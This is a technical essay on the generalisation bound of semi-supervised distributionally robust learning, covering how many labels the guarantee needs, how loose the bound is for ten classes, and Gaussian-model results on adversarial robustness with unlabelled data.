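The amount by which the bound can fail shrinks to zero as λ grows, which makes the jump at infinity less strange. For positive λ, the soft minimum is at least the largest loss minus log|Y|/λ, where |Y| is the number of labels, so ρ_λ is at least −log|Y|/λ for every classifier. With ten classes and λ = 100, the objective can fall short of E[φ] + γε by at most 0.023. Adding that amount to the bound makes it valid at any supervision ratio, even if the MSR is unknown. The condition on labels therefore matters mainly when λ is negative or only slightly positive.

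### The generalisation theorem

The theorem applies to a finite training set of n images drawn from the true distribution P₀. The loss must be continuous, with values between −B and B. If the supervision ratio satisfies

η ≥ MSR(λ, ζ), with ζ = 4B√( log(1/δ) / 2n ) + 4𝓡

then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every budget ε ≥ 0,

max over P in B_ε(P₀) of E_P[ℓ] ≤ R̂(θ̂) + 2B√( log(1/δ) / 2n ) + 2𝓡

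The left side is the robust risk of the trained classifier θ̂, which exactly minimises the SSDRL objective R̂. The complexity term 𝓡 is an adversarial version of the one in the simpler two-class guarantee. Each image gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and 𝓡 measures how well the worst-case losses of the best-matching classifier correlate with these signs. Each unlabelled image counts once for every possible label, so 𝓡 is larger when there are many classes.

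The margin is exactly 2D, where D is the allowance on the right-hand side of the bound. The reason for the factor of two is clear from the proof.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured objective lies within D of its expected value for every classifier in the family at once.
2. A classifier outside ψ might look better than it is by D, while φ* looks worse than it is by D. An expected difference of 2D is enough to keep the outsider from winning, and this is what the condition on η provides.
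3. Training therefore selects a classifier in ψ. Its expected objective is at least its robust risk, and its measured objective is at most D lower.

With 50,000 images, B = 2.3 and δ = 5%, the first part of ζ is about 0.05. Najafi and colleagues argue that the complexity term vanishes as n grows for any family with a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility), including neural networks, however strong the adversary. Their proof wrongly treats the worst case of an average as an upper bound on the average of worst cases, which can be larger. The term does vanish for a finite list of classifiers, but the proof doesn't establish whether it does for a neural network. If it doesn't, the margin never shrinks to zero.

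The theorem also assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that each image has the same probability η of being labelled, independently of its content and of the other images. Keeping a random 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels nearly satisfies this assumption. If each label were instead kept independently with probability 8%, the number kept would usually be within about 120 of 4,000.

The assumption is much less safe outside benchmarks. *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2022) surveys the ways in which labelled and unlabelled data differ. Unlabelled images from the internet often show objects that belong to none of the labelled classes. In drug discovery, some properties take years to measure, so the labelled examples tend to be drugs whose properties researchers already know.

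No proportion of labels is enough if the labelled images are selected in the wrong way. The good and bad classifiers from the earlier example, with losses of 0.1 and 2.3, have the same loss on the labelled images if annotators label only images on which the two agree. They also have the same loss on the unlabelled images for any λ, so they tie even if annotators label half of the dataset.

### Why the requirement is a proportion

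The two-classifier example also shows how adding unlabelled data affects the label requirement. Suppose ζ is 0.11 with 50,000 images and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for a fixed pair of classifiers. At λ = −∞, the number of labels needed is as follows.

| Training images | ζ | Labels needed against the bad classifier | Labels needed against the overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
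| 50,000 | 0.11 | 5,000 (10%) | 7,000 (14%) |
| 500,000 | 0.035 | 15,800 (3.2%) | 44,900 (9.0%) |
| 5,000,000 | 0.011 | 50,000 (1%) | 370,000 (7.4%) |

As n grows, the proportion of labels needed falls in both columns, although the number needed rises. Against the bad classifier, the number grows with the square root of n, because unlabelled images favour neither classifier and the labels only have to overcome sampling error. Against the overconfident classifier, the proportion never falls below 6.7%, because each unlabelled image favours the wrong classifier by 0.1 and adding more of them means more labelled images are needed to outweigh them.

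Yet the task itself needs very few labels. The bad classifier is wrong on half the images, so if a developer labels ten at random, the chance that it gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024. Ten labelled images alone would usually be enough to tell the classifiers apart.

The large numbers arise because SSDRL gives every image equal weight. In the derivation of the MSR, η appears only as the weight on the labelled images. A developer who gave those images a fixed total weight w would need w ≥ MSR instead of η ≥ MSR. The number of labels would then matter through the sampling error, which ζ would have to cover, so the guarantee would require a minimum number of labels rather than a minimum proportion. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Najafi and colleagues used 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled images in each training step, so 20% of the images in a step had labels, compared with 8% of the dataset. Unless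 they corrected for this in the loss, the labelled images had more weight than the theorem assumes, and the theorem does not quite describe the objective they trained on.

### Clusters and compatibility

A low MSR at negative λ requires unlabelled images to favour good classifiers over bad ones. The usual reason to expect this is the cluster assumption that inputs in the same dense region tend to share a label. A good decision boundary then runs through sparse regions.

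The adversarial loss penalises a boundary that cuts through a cluster, because an adversary can push many images across it, making the loss high whichever label is correct. Suppose a rival to the good classifier has a loss of 1.5 under both labels on half the inputs and matches the good classifier on the rest. At λ = −∞, the rival's average soft minimum is 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the good classifier. Unlabelled images are enough to reject the rival, so the MSR for this pair is zero.

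Swapped class names cannot be detected without labels, however clear the clusters are. Swapping the good classifier's two labels leaves the soft minimum unchanged on every image but gives a true loss of 2.3. Excluding the swapped classifier requires a supervision ratio of ζ/2.2 at every finite λ, which is 5% at ζ = 0.11. Neural networks can swap their outputs this way, so the MSR for a realistic family is unlikely to reach zero at the moderate values of λ that were enough in the first example.

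The cluster assumption can also be false. For example, two bell-shaped classes of equal width and size merge into a single peak when their centres are close together. The best boundary then runs through the densest part of the data, and a method that looks for a boundary in sparse regions will move away from it.

Najafi and colleagues regard the MSR as more fundamental than the cluster assumption because its definition does not involve clusters. The relationship between inputs and labels can take any form, provided the family contains classifiers that capture it. If there is no such relationship, or no classifier in the family can represent it, the MSR rises towards 1 and the learner has to choose a large λ.

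This resembles an older idea from Balcan and Blum's *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, in which the developer specifies a compatibility score between 0 and 1 for each classifier on each input. The score might be low, for instance, when an input lies close to the decision boundary. One minus the average score acts as an "unlabeled error rate", which the developer can estimate without labels. The developer then uses unlabelled data to narrow the search to classifiers with high compatibility, and labelled data to choose among them.

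In their account, the value of unlabelled data depends on how compatible the correct classifier is and on how many wrong classifiers the score rules out. If the inputs are spread evenly through a ball, there are no clusters for a classifier to cut through, so a score based on clusters rules out nothing. In the MSR, the soft minimum takes the place of the unlabelled error rate. The MSR reflects both conditions because it is low when φ* has a small soft minimum and its rivals have larger ones.

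Balcan and Blum state their requirements as numbers of examples, and under strong assumptions a single labelled example is enough. Their algorithm can learn from one when every input comes with two descriptions that are independent given the label, and a linear classifier works on each description. Extra unlabelled data does no harm in that setting, because it only improves the estimate of compatibility.

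### Why nobody can check the condition directly

A developer can measure Balcan and Blum's compatibility score on unlabelled data, but can't measure the MSR this way. GAP, Γ and Λ depend on the expected loss under the true labels across the whole distribution, and finding them involves searching over every classifier in the family. Najafi and colleagues leave empirical estimates of the MSR to future work.

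No later work seems to have determined this proportion. Among later work that uses the method, *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) restates the SSDRL objective and the roles of optimism and pessimism. Saberi and colleagues, who include Najafi, work with the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples instead of a ratio. They say the exact trade-off between the two is not fully known, even for data made up of two Gaussian classes.

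Some values of the MSR can be worked out without data, and they are discouraging for hard pseudo-labels. The best classifier φ* must belong to ψ, because otherwise GAP is zero and no positive margin is possible. With hard pseudo-labels (λ = −∞), its adversarial loss must therefore be lowest on the true label for practically every input. If even the best classifier in the family gets some fraction of images wrong, as on any difficult dataset, the MSR is 1 and the theorem requires every example to be labelled. The guarantee therefore depends on using soft labels.

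Najafi and colleagues trained at λ = −1 with supervision ratios of at most 8%. They chose a negative λ because deep networks were known to perform well on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. That is a reasonable ground for optimism, but it does not show that any of their ratios exceeds the MSR. They still conclude from the low adversarial losses in their experiments that the method can provide "a reliable certificate of robustness for test samples" through the theorem. This conclusion cannot be supported without the missing estimate of the MSR, and even with it the theorem would not certify any individual sample.

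Once a model has been trained, the bound requires only that ρ_λ ≥ 0 for that model, so a developer could check this condition instead of relying on the MSR. They could estimate ρ_λ by comparing the soft minimum with the loss under the true label on fresh labelled images. But they could also use those images to estimate the model's expected adversarial loss directly, which would give a Hoeffding bound on the robust risk without the MSR.

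## What a smaller proportion of labels costs in the strength of the bound

A developer with too few labels for the guarantee at one value of λ can often meet the condition by raising λ. But λ also determines how much loss each unlabelled image adds to the SSDRL objective, and the objective makes up most of the bound. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is E[φ] + γε, the most that the duality argument allows, plus a surplus of

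(1 − η)·ρ_λ(φ)

The guarantee holds only if this surplus is zero or positive. Raising λ increases ρ_λ, and having fewer labels increases 1 − η, so a developer who raises λ to use fewer labels loosens the bound in both ways.

### Trading labels for a looser bound

In the earlier example, a good classifier has an adversarial loss of 0.1 on the true label and 2.3 on the other, while a bad classifier has these losses reversed on half the images. With a safety margin of 0.11, the minimum supervision ratio (MSR) is 10% for every negative λ and zero when λ is 0 or greater.

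With 10% of labels, the developer can use λ = −∞, where each unlabelled image adds the smaller of its two losses. Leaving out γε and the sampling terms, the bound for the good classifier is

0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.10

This is exactly its true adversarial loss. With 5% of labels, λ must be at least 0, where each unlabelled image adds the average of its two losses, which is 1.2. The bound is then

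0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.145

The classifier is the same and its true adversarial loss is still 0.10, but the bound is more than eleven times that loss. The bound is just below 1.2, the true loss of the classifier that gets half the images wrong.

The bound jumps in this case because the MSR drops to zero all at once. The MSR falls more gradually when the rival is the overconfident classifier, which has losses of 0 and 3 and is also wrong on half the images.

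| Proportion of labels | Lowest λ allowed | Bound for the good classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | −∞ | 0.10 |
| 10.6% | −1 | 0.63 |
| 2.9% | −0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0% | about −0.4 | 0.97 |

The first labels saved are the expensive ones. Going from 14% to 10.6% multiplies the bound by six, while giving up all the remaining labels raises it by only about another half. (The last row is possible only because this family doesn't include the good classifier with its class names swapped, which no amount of unlabelled data could rule out.)

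### How loose the bound is with ten classes

Najafi and colleagues used λ = −1 and 8% of the labels on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Imagine a perfect classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 1 on every image and that no adversary can affect. Its log loss on the labelled images is zero. On the unlabelled images, the soft minimum at λ = −1 is log 10 whatever the classifier predicts, so the objective is

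0.92 × log 10 = 2.12

A classifier that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 10% has a log loss of log 10, or 2.30, and no adversary can increase that loss. At these settings, a perfect classifier improves on uniform guessing by only 0.18. These figures come from putting Najafi and colleagues' settings into their formula, and their paper does not report them.

A bound on the log loss can also be turned into a bound on the error rate. If a classifier gets an image wrong, it gave the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss there is at least log 2, or 0.69. The robust error is therefore at most the bound divided by log 2. For a bound of 2.12, that is 306%, which means nothing. For the perfect classifier's bound to limit the error to anything below 100% at λ = −1, the supervision ratio would have to satisfy

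η > 1 − log 2 / log|Y|

This is 70% for ten classes and 90% for 1,000. Proving that the perfect classifier has a robust error of at most 10% on ten classes would take 97% of the labels.

Raising λ above −1 cannot lower the objective, because the soft minimum never decreases as λ increases. With log loss and 8% of the labels, the objective is at least 2.12 for every classifier and every λ ≥ −1.

Lowering λ reduces the bound. For the perfect classifier, each unlabelled image adds (log 10)/|λ|, which shrinks to zero as λ goes to minus infinity. But each image adds the same amount for a classifier that is fully confident and wrong. The generalisation theorem requires a bounded loss, so suppose the developer caps the log loss at 10 (which leaves 2.12 practically unchanged). A fully confident classifier with an error rate of e then has a true loss of 10e, even without an adversary. Its ρ_λ is non-negative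 only if 10e is at most (log 10)/|λ|.

| λ | Bound on the perfect classifier's loss | Implied bound on its error | Highest error rate at which ρ_λ ≥ 0 for a fully confident classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.12 | none | 23% |
| −10 | 0.21 | 31% | 2.3% |
| −100 | 0.02 | 3.1% | 0.23% |

At λ = −10, a fully confident classifier must classify at least 97.7% of images correctly for the objective to be a valid bound. Even for a perfect classifier, the bound would only guarantee an error of at most 31%. Real networks are often less than fully confident when they are wrong, which loosens the requirement in the last column. But the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 6.4% of images wrong even before an adversary alters them.

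### How the number of classes affects sampling error

The full bound also includes an allowance for sampling error, part of which is the complexity term 𝓡. It is a version of Rademacher complexity, the standard measure of how well a family of functions f can match random signs σ_i:

E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σ_i·f(z_i) ]

For the adversarial version, Najafi and colleagues give the upper bound

𝓡 ≤ C·√(dim/n)·( √η + √(1 − η)·|Y| )

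where C is a constant and dim is the VC dimension of the family. The two terms in brackets can be read as separate sources of noise. Random signs on ηn labelled images partly cancel, leaving a sum that grows with √(ηn), and dividing by n gives √η/√n. The (1 − η)n unlabelled images produce √(1 − η)/√n in the same way, but for each of the |Y| labels, and the formula adds all of these up.

Whether unlabelled images reduce this term can be checked by discarding them. That leaves ηn fully labelled images, for which the formula gives C·√(dim/(ηn)). Keeping the unlabelled images gives a smaller value only if

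√η + √(1 − η)·|Y| < 1/√η

Multiplying both sides by √η and rearranging turns this into

η < 1/(1 + |Y|²)

The threshold is 20% for two classes, about 1% for ten, and one labelled image in a million for 1,000. The paper does not include this calculation either. It poses a problem for the paper's experiments, which are all above the threshold because all three datasets have ten classes and all three supervision ratios exceed 1%.

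| Dataset | Labelled images | Supervision ratio | Factor using all images | Factor using only labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 of 60,000 | 1.7% | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| SVHN | 1,000 of 73,257 | 1.4% | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 of 50,000 | 8% | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Each factor multiplies C·√(dim/n), where n is the total number of images. On CIFAR-10, adding the unlabelled images makes this part of the bound almost three times as large. A developer with 4,000 labels would need more than 400,000 unlabelled images before adding them reduced this part of the bound. The supervision ratio would then be below 1%, and the MSR condition would be harder to meet.

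The formula is only an upper bound, and probably a loose one, so this doesn't show that the unlabelled images made the models worse. The factor |Y| is the most likely reason the bound is loose. In ordinary supervised learning, early bounds also grew in proportion to the number of classes. *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019) describes how later work reduced this growth to the square root of the number of classes, and then to the logarithm. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2017) obtained logarithmic growth for one kind of support vector machine by using the fact that its loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in any class score.

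Similarly, if no label's loss changes by more than 0.1, the soft minimum can't either, however many labels there are. A similar proof might therefore work for SSDRL, although Lei and colleagues' results don't cover an adversary. Replacing |Y| with √|Y| would raise the threshold for ten classes from 1% to 9%, just enough to include the CIFAR-10 experiment. Replacing it with log|Y| would raise it to about 16%, ignoring any change in the constants.

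Even the existing formula shrinks to zero as unlabelled images accumulate, but 𝓡 limits only how far the objective is from its own average, not from the true risk. The difference between that average and the true adversarial loss includes (1 − η)·ρ_λ, which more unlabelled images do not reduce, so the formula does not imply that they can replace labels. This is consistent with what is known about ordinary learning. *Relatively Smart* (2026) summarises a long line of work as showing that unlabelled data does not improve worst-case error rates when the data distribution can be anything, although it can help greatly with particular distributions or under compatibility assumptions.

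### Whether more data removes the sampling error

The formula for 𝓡 does not include ε or γ, so it gives the same value for a strong adversary as for a weak one. Najafi and colleagues state that the formula holds regardless of the adversary's budget. Their proof doesn't establish this because of the error with worst cases and averages described earlier. A counterexample published the same year shows that the claim is false in general.

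Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, start with m images whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each subset of these images, they define a classifier that labels every input positive except one isolated point near each image in the subset. No two classifiers share any of these points. The family is very simple by the usual measure, VC dimension, which is at most 1 because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels.

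If all m images are positive, an adversary can fool each classifier on exactly the images in that classifier's subset by moving them to the isolated points. Every possible pattern of robust errors on the m images therefore occurs for some classifier, so the robust losses can match any random signs. This can happen for any m, so no function of the ordinary VC dimension can bound the complexity of the robust losses.

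Training can fail as a result. For any sample size, Montasser and colleagues construct a family of classifiers with VC dimension at most 1 that defeats any method that has to choose from the family. For each such method, there is a data distribution on which one classifier in the family has zero robust risk, but the method has at least a 1/7 probability of choosing one with robust risk above 1/8. SSDRL has to choose from its family, so it is open to the same problem. Najafi and colleagues assume a continuous loss, which excludes isolated points, but a narrow enough spike in the loss around each point would have the same effect. These families are designed to make learning hard, and neural networks may behave much better, but that would have to be shown for networks specifically.

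Other bounds show how the adversary's strength can matter. The one in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) applies when the adversary has k possible versions of each input. Its main term is proportional to

√( k·log(3k)·VC/n )

Increasing the number of versions from one (no adversary) to 100 makes this about 23 times larger. An adversary that can choose any point in a ball has infinitely many versions, so the formula gives no bound.

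*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proves that, for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is never below the ordinary one and must grow with the input dimension unless the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is bounded. This is because changing every input value by ε can shift the classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁. This sum can be as large as the Euclidean norm ‖w‖₂ times the square root of the input dimension, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The squared Euclidean cost in SSDRL avoids this problem for linear classifiers, because moving an image by a Euclidean distance d shifts the score by at most d‖w‖₂.

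For deep networks, earlier researchers mostly bounded substitutes for the adversarial complexity. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave the first bound on the complexity itself, by counting how many representative functions it takes to approximate all the network's worst-case losses. SSDRL's theorem lacks this kind of result. However, the 2026 bound is for fully labelled data and would still have to be extended to the soft minimum over missing labels. No one seems to have done this or tightened the SSDRL bound in any other way.

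### Giving the labelled images more weight

The label requirement applies to the proportion of images that are labelled only because SSDRL gives every image equal weight. If a developer gives the labelled images a total weight w and shares the remaining 1 − w among the unlabelled ones, the requirement becomes w ≥ MSR.

The developer can choose w freely but has to accept the resulting sampling error. With m labelled and u unlabelled images, the allowance is no longer proportional to 1/√n but to

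√( w²/m + (1 − w)²/u )

The two are the same when w equals the labelled share of the data. A larger w puts more weight on the m labelled images, so the requirement becomes a number of labels large enough to keep the first term small. This is an inference from the proof, not a theorem that Najafi and colleagues state. The later method of Saberi and colleagues also weights labelled and unlabelled data separately, and their bounds depend on the number of each.

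In the earlier example of the good and bad classifiers, suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 images are now labelled. At equal weights the margin is 0.11, and the theorem's allowance for sampling error is half of that. The developer has four options, all calculated with the same constants.

| What the developer trains on | λ | Objective | Sampling allowance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, equally weighted | 0 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
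| The labelled images only | not needed | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The labelled images and 10,000 of the others | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| All images, with 10.3% of the weight on the labelled ones | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

With equal weights, using all the data gives by far the worst bound, and discarding 37,500 unlabelled images improves it from 1.20 to 0.21. Reweighting improves the bound further because it allows λ = −∞ without discarding any images. In this example, slightly more than 500 labels satisfy the reweighted condition, however many unlabelled images there are, whereas with equal weights a dataset of five million images needs 50,000 labels.

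Reweighting does not lower the MSR. If the MSR is 1, all the weight must go to the labelled images, and the method reduces to supervised learning. Reweighting also does little to improve the ten-class bound at λ = −1, where the perfect classifier's objective is (1 − w)·log 10. Najafi and colleagues drew 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled images for each CIFAR-10 training step, and in other runs they drew 64 of each. If the weights matched these proportions, the perfect classifier's objective would be 1.84 in the first case and 1.15 in the second. Both are above 0.69, and the bound on the error rate is informative only below that value.

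Another approach avoids filling in the missing labels altogether. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) belongs to a line of research that rewrites the risk so that unlabelled data can help to estimate it without a cluster assumption. The simplest version has two classes and a known proportion π of positive examples. The average loss of the unlabelled images under the label "negative" is correct for the real negatives and wrong for the positives, but labelled positives can be used to subtract the mistake:

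E[φ(x, y)] = π·E_positive[ φ(x, +) − φ(x, −) ] + E_unlabelled[ φ(x, −) ]

For the good classifier with equal classes, this is 0.5 × (0.1 − 2.3) + 1.2 = 0.10, the true value. For the bad classifier it is 1.2, also the true value. The identity holds for any function of the image and the label, including the adversarial loss. A bound based on it would therefore have no ρ_λ term and no minimum proportion of labels, only a sampling error that depends on the number of labelled positives and unlabelled images. However, the estimate subtracts one loss from another, so a flexible network could push it below zero on the training data. The 2026 paper does not consider an adversary, and this version of the robust bound has yet to be worked out.

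### What the experiments measured

In 2019, Najafi and colleagues compared SSDRL's error on unaltered test images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with that of several other methods. They described its overall performance as comparable to the state of the art at the time.

The most informative comparison is with virtual adversarial training (VAT), which three of the four researchers had helped develop. For each image, VAT searches for the small perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, then trains the network to reduce that change. This step needs no labels, and VAT has no risk guarantee.

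At λ = −1, SSDRL does something very similar to its unlabelled images. As shown earlier, the unlabelled term then only penalises the adversary's gains g_y. When these are small, the penalty is close to their average, weighted by the predicted probabilities p_y:

Σ_y p_y·g_y

Each gain is the increase in log loss minus the price of moving the image. If the adversary had to use the same altered image x′ for every label, the average increase in log loss would be

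Σ_y p_y(x)·log( p_y(x)/p_y(x′) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the change, which VAT also penalises. SSDRL differs mainly in two ways. Its adversary chooses a separate altered image for each label, which takes ten searches per image instead of one, and it penalises distance from the original image, whereas VAT limits it. The two methods would probably produce similar classifiers at this setting. Good results for SSDRL therefore support penalising instability near unlabelled images, but they provide little evidence about the MSR or the bound, since VAT needs neither.

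The researchers also varied λ and found that the test error jumped when λ went from negative to positive. This is probably because the log loss pulls predictions towards equal probabilities when λ is above −1. With more than 90% of the images unlabelled, the labelled ones may not be able to counteract this pull. The trained network therefore did worst at the values of λ for which the theorem requires the fewest labels. In the two-classifier example, raising λ loosened the bound without changing the good classifier, but in these experiments it also made the classifier worse.

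Najafi and colleagues used a single number of labels for each dataset, so we cannot tell from their results how performance or the bound changes with fewer labels. The supervision ratio ranges from 1.4% to 8% across the datasets, but the images also differ in difficulty. They claim a reliable certificate without an estimate of the MSR, and even if every ratio had exceeded the MSR, the CIFAR-10 bound at λ = −1 would have been too high to rule out an error rate of 100%.

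A researcher could estimate ρ_λ for these networks without new labels, because all three datasets label every training image and the experiments only hid most of those labels. Repeating the estimate at several supervision ratios would show the ratio at which the objective starts to understate the loss of the classifier that training selects.

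## How many labels suffice when each class is a Gaussian cloud

The minimum supervision ratio is a proportion because unlabelled images can outweigh labelled ones in SSDRL. A developer who knows more about how the data are distributed can sometimes manage with a fixed number of labels, however many unlabelled examples there are. Three of the four groups that worked on the question in 2019 proved this for the same simple model of the data, introduced in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Their theorems bound the robust error over the whole distribution, so they are risk guarantees, but only for data that follow the model.

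### Two clouds and an adversary

The model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs of class +1 scatter around a point μ and inputs of class −1 around −μ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues set the length of μ to √d, so a typical coordinate of μ is about 1 in size, and an ε of 0.25 is about a quarter of a typical coordinate.

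A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so only the direction of θ matters. Let a be the cosine of the angle between θ and μ, and let s = ‖μ‖/σ be the distance from the origin to a class centre in standard deviations. The error formulas that Carmon and colleagues derive then become

standard error = Q(s·a)

robust error ≤ Q( s·(a − ε) )

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, which is 16% at t = 1 and 0.1% at t = 3.1. The adversary's best attack shifts every coordinate by ε against the classifier, which does no more damage than lowering a by ε. A classifier is therefore robust once a is clearly greater than ε, and the learning task is to estimate a direction.

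Carmon and colleagues set σ² = √(n₀d), so roughly n₀ labels give useful standard accuracy. If n₀ = 10, d = 10⁹ and ε = 0.25, then σ² is 100,000 and s is 100. A classifier pointing exactly along μ then has a robust error of at most Q(75), which is effectively zero.

### The price of robustness in labels alone

The obvious way to estimate μ is to multiply each labelled input by its label, which moves both clouds onto μ, and take the average. With m labels, the noise left in each coordinate has a variance of σ²/m, and when d is large

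a ≈ 1/√(1 + σ²/m)

In the example, ten labels give a = 0.01, so the estimated direction is more than 89 degrees away from the true one. The classifier still gets 84% of unaltered inputs right because the clouds are so far apart. But because 0.01 is far below 0.25, an adversary can fool it on almost every input. A robust error of 0.1% requires a to be about 0.28, which takes about 8,600 labels.

Carmon and colleagues prove that the averaging classifier has an expected robust error of at most 0.001 if

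m ≥ n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀)

The right-hand side equals 4ε²σ², or 25,000 labels in the example, so the theorem requires about three times as many labels as the approximate formula. Schmidt and colleagues' original version has the same form. When σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one label is enough for 1% standard error, while 1% robust error takes a number of labels proportional to ε²√d.

A better algorithm cannot close this gap. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learner, linear or not, has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if it has too few examples. In Carmon and colleagues' setting, too few means

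m ≤ n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d)

which is 37 labels in the example. The proof draws μ at random and considers what the learner can know about it. While data is scarce, the learner's best estimate of μ is close to zero in every coordinate. If every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract the estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. As far as the learner can tell, the two classes then look the same, so it can only guess. The adversary doesn't even need to know which classifier the learner chose. Evaluating the probability in the proof directly, instead of using the simplified bound, raises the figure from 37 to about 135 labels. The true requirement in the example is therefore somewhere between 135 and 8,600.

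The theorem proves a gap only in very high dimensions. For the lower bound to exceed n₀, ε²√(d/n₀) must be greater than 8 log d. With ε = 0.25 and n₀ = 1, the input dimension d must be at least about 3.8 million, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The model shows how robustness can require more data than accuracy does, but it is a poor guide to how much more data a classifier of small images needs.

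*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) removes several of the original assumptions. It allows the clouds to be close together and the noise to differ between directions. The excess robust error, the amount above the best achievable, shrinks in proportion to d/m, and the paper proves that no method using only labelled data can achieve a faster rate. The multiplier depends on how far apart the clouds are after the adversary moves them as close together as it can.

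This can be very different from their original distance. In one of the paper's examples, μ has a length of 6, σ is 1 and ε is 6/√d. Without an adversary, the problem is equally easy whichever direction μ points. If μ is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the adversary can cancel it completely, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. If μ lies along a single coordinate, the adversary hardly matters in high dimensions, and the best robust error is about one in a billion.

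### How pseudo-labels replace labels

Carmon and colleagues average the labelled examples to get a rough classifier, then use it to give each unlabelled input a pseudo-label. They multiply each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and average the results. This second average is the final classifier, and it does not include the labelled examples.

An input with a correct pseudo-label contributes μ plus noise, and one with a wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ plus noise. Let r be the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. The average of u unlabelled inputs is then rμ plus noise with a variance of about σ²/u in each coordinate. Wrong pseudo-labels make the signal shorter without changing its direction, so

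a ≈ 1/√( 1 + σ²/(r²u) )

As long as r is positive, a approaches 1 as unlabelled inputs accumulate.

The pseudo-labels depend on the noise in the inputs, which complicates the proof because the noise doesn't average out exactly. But each pseudo-label depends on the noise only in the direction in which the rough classifier points. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-labels and cancels as usual, so the effect of this dependence is small when d is large.

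The resulting theorem requires at least n₀ labels and

u ≥ n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀)

unlabelled inputs, and it guarantees an expected robust error of at most 0.001. In the example, 10 labels and 1.8 million unlabelled inputs do the work of 25,000 labels. The theorem also requires ε²√(d/n₀), which is 625 here, to exceed a constant that Carmon and colleagues do not specify. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can tell from the statement alone whether it covers this example.

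The approximate formula suggests that the conclusion holds with plenty of room to spare. The factor of 288 is so large mainly because the proof assumes only that r is at least 1/6, whereas ten labels give an r of 0.68. The table shows how many unlabelled inputs the formula requires for a robust error of 0.1%. (These are calculations for the example, not results that Carmon and colleagues report.)

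| Labels | Correct pseudo-labels | Unlabelled inputs needed | Labels as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 139,000 | 0.0007% |
| 10 | 84% | 18,400 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 8,600 | 1.1% |

With 100 labels, semi-supervised learning needs 8,600 unlabelled inputs, the same as the number of labels that supervised learning needs. The pseudo-labels are then accurate enough that unlabelled inputs are as useful as labelled ones. With very few labels, halving their number roughly doubles the unlabelled inputs required, and there is no sharp minimum at n₀.

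### Getting by with one label

Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the same procedure, one label and cε²√d unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. They don't specify the constant c.

This result is for an easier problem than Carmon and colleagues', though it sounds stronger. With n₀ = 1, their theorem also needs only one label, and it allows 32 times as much noise. At Uesato and colleagues' noise limit, a single label gives almost perfect pseudo-labels in high dimensions and is nearly enough for robustness. For d = 10⁹ and ε = 0.25, the averaging formula implies that three labelled examples would be enough without unlabelled data. The number of labels that unlabelled data saves grows with √d, so it becomes large only in still higher dimensions.

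Zhai and colleagues use unlabelled data without pseudo-labels, by finding the direction v in which the unlabelled inputs vary most (the first principal component). The noise has variance σ² in every direction, and the gap between the two clouds adds d to the variance along μ. In the example, the variance is about 10,000 times larger along μ than in any direction at right angles to it. So v lines up with either μ or −μ, and a single labelled input shows which. They prove that the robust error is at most 1% with high probability when σ is of order d^(1/4) and ε is at most 1/2.

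The theorem requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d, not √d. Its proof assumes more inputs than coordinates, so it would need over a billion in the example. This is probably a weakness of the proof, not the method. The standard formula for the accuracy of principal components in high dimensions gives about 8,600 unlabelled inputs, the same as for labelled ones.

The proportion of labels can shrink towards zero in this model because labels are needed only to identify which cloud belongs to which class. Unlabelled inputs can provide everything else. Unlike in SSDRL, the labelled examples determine this separately, so no amount of unlabelled data can outweigh them. The ten labels in Carmon and colleagues' guarantee are about 0.0006% of the data, and ten times as many unlabelled inputs would reduce this to 0.00006%.

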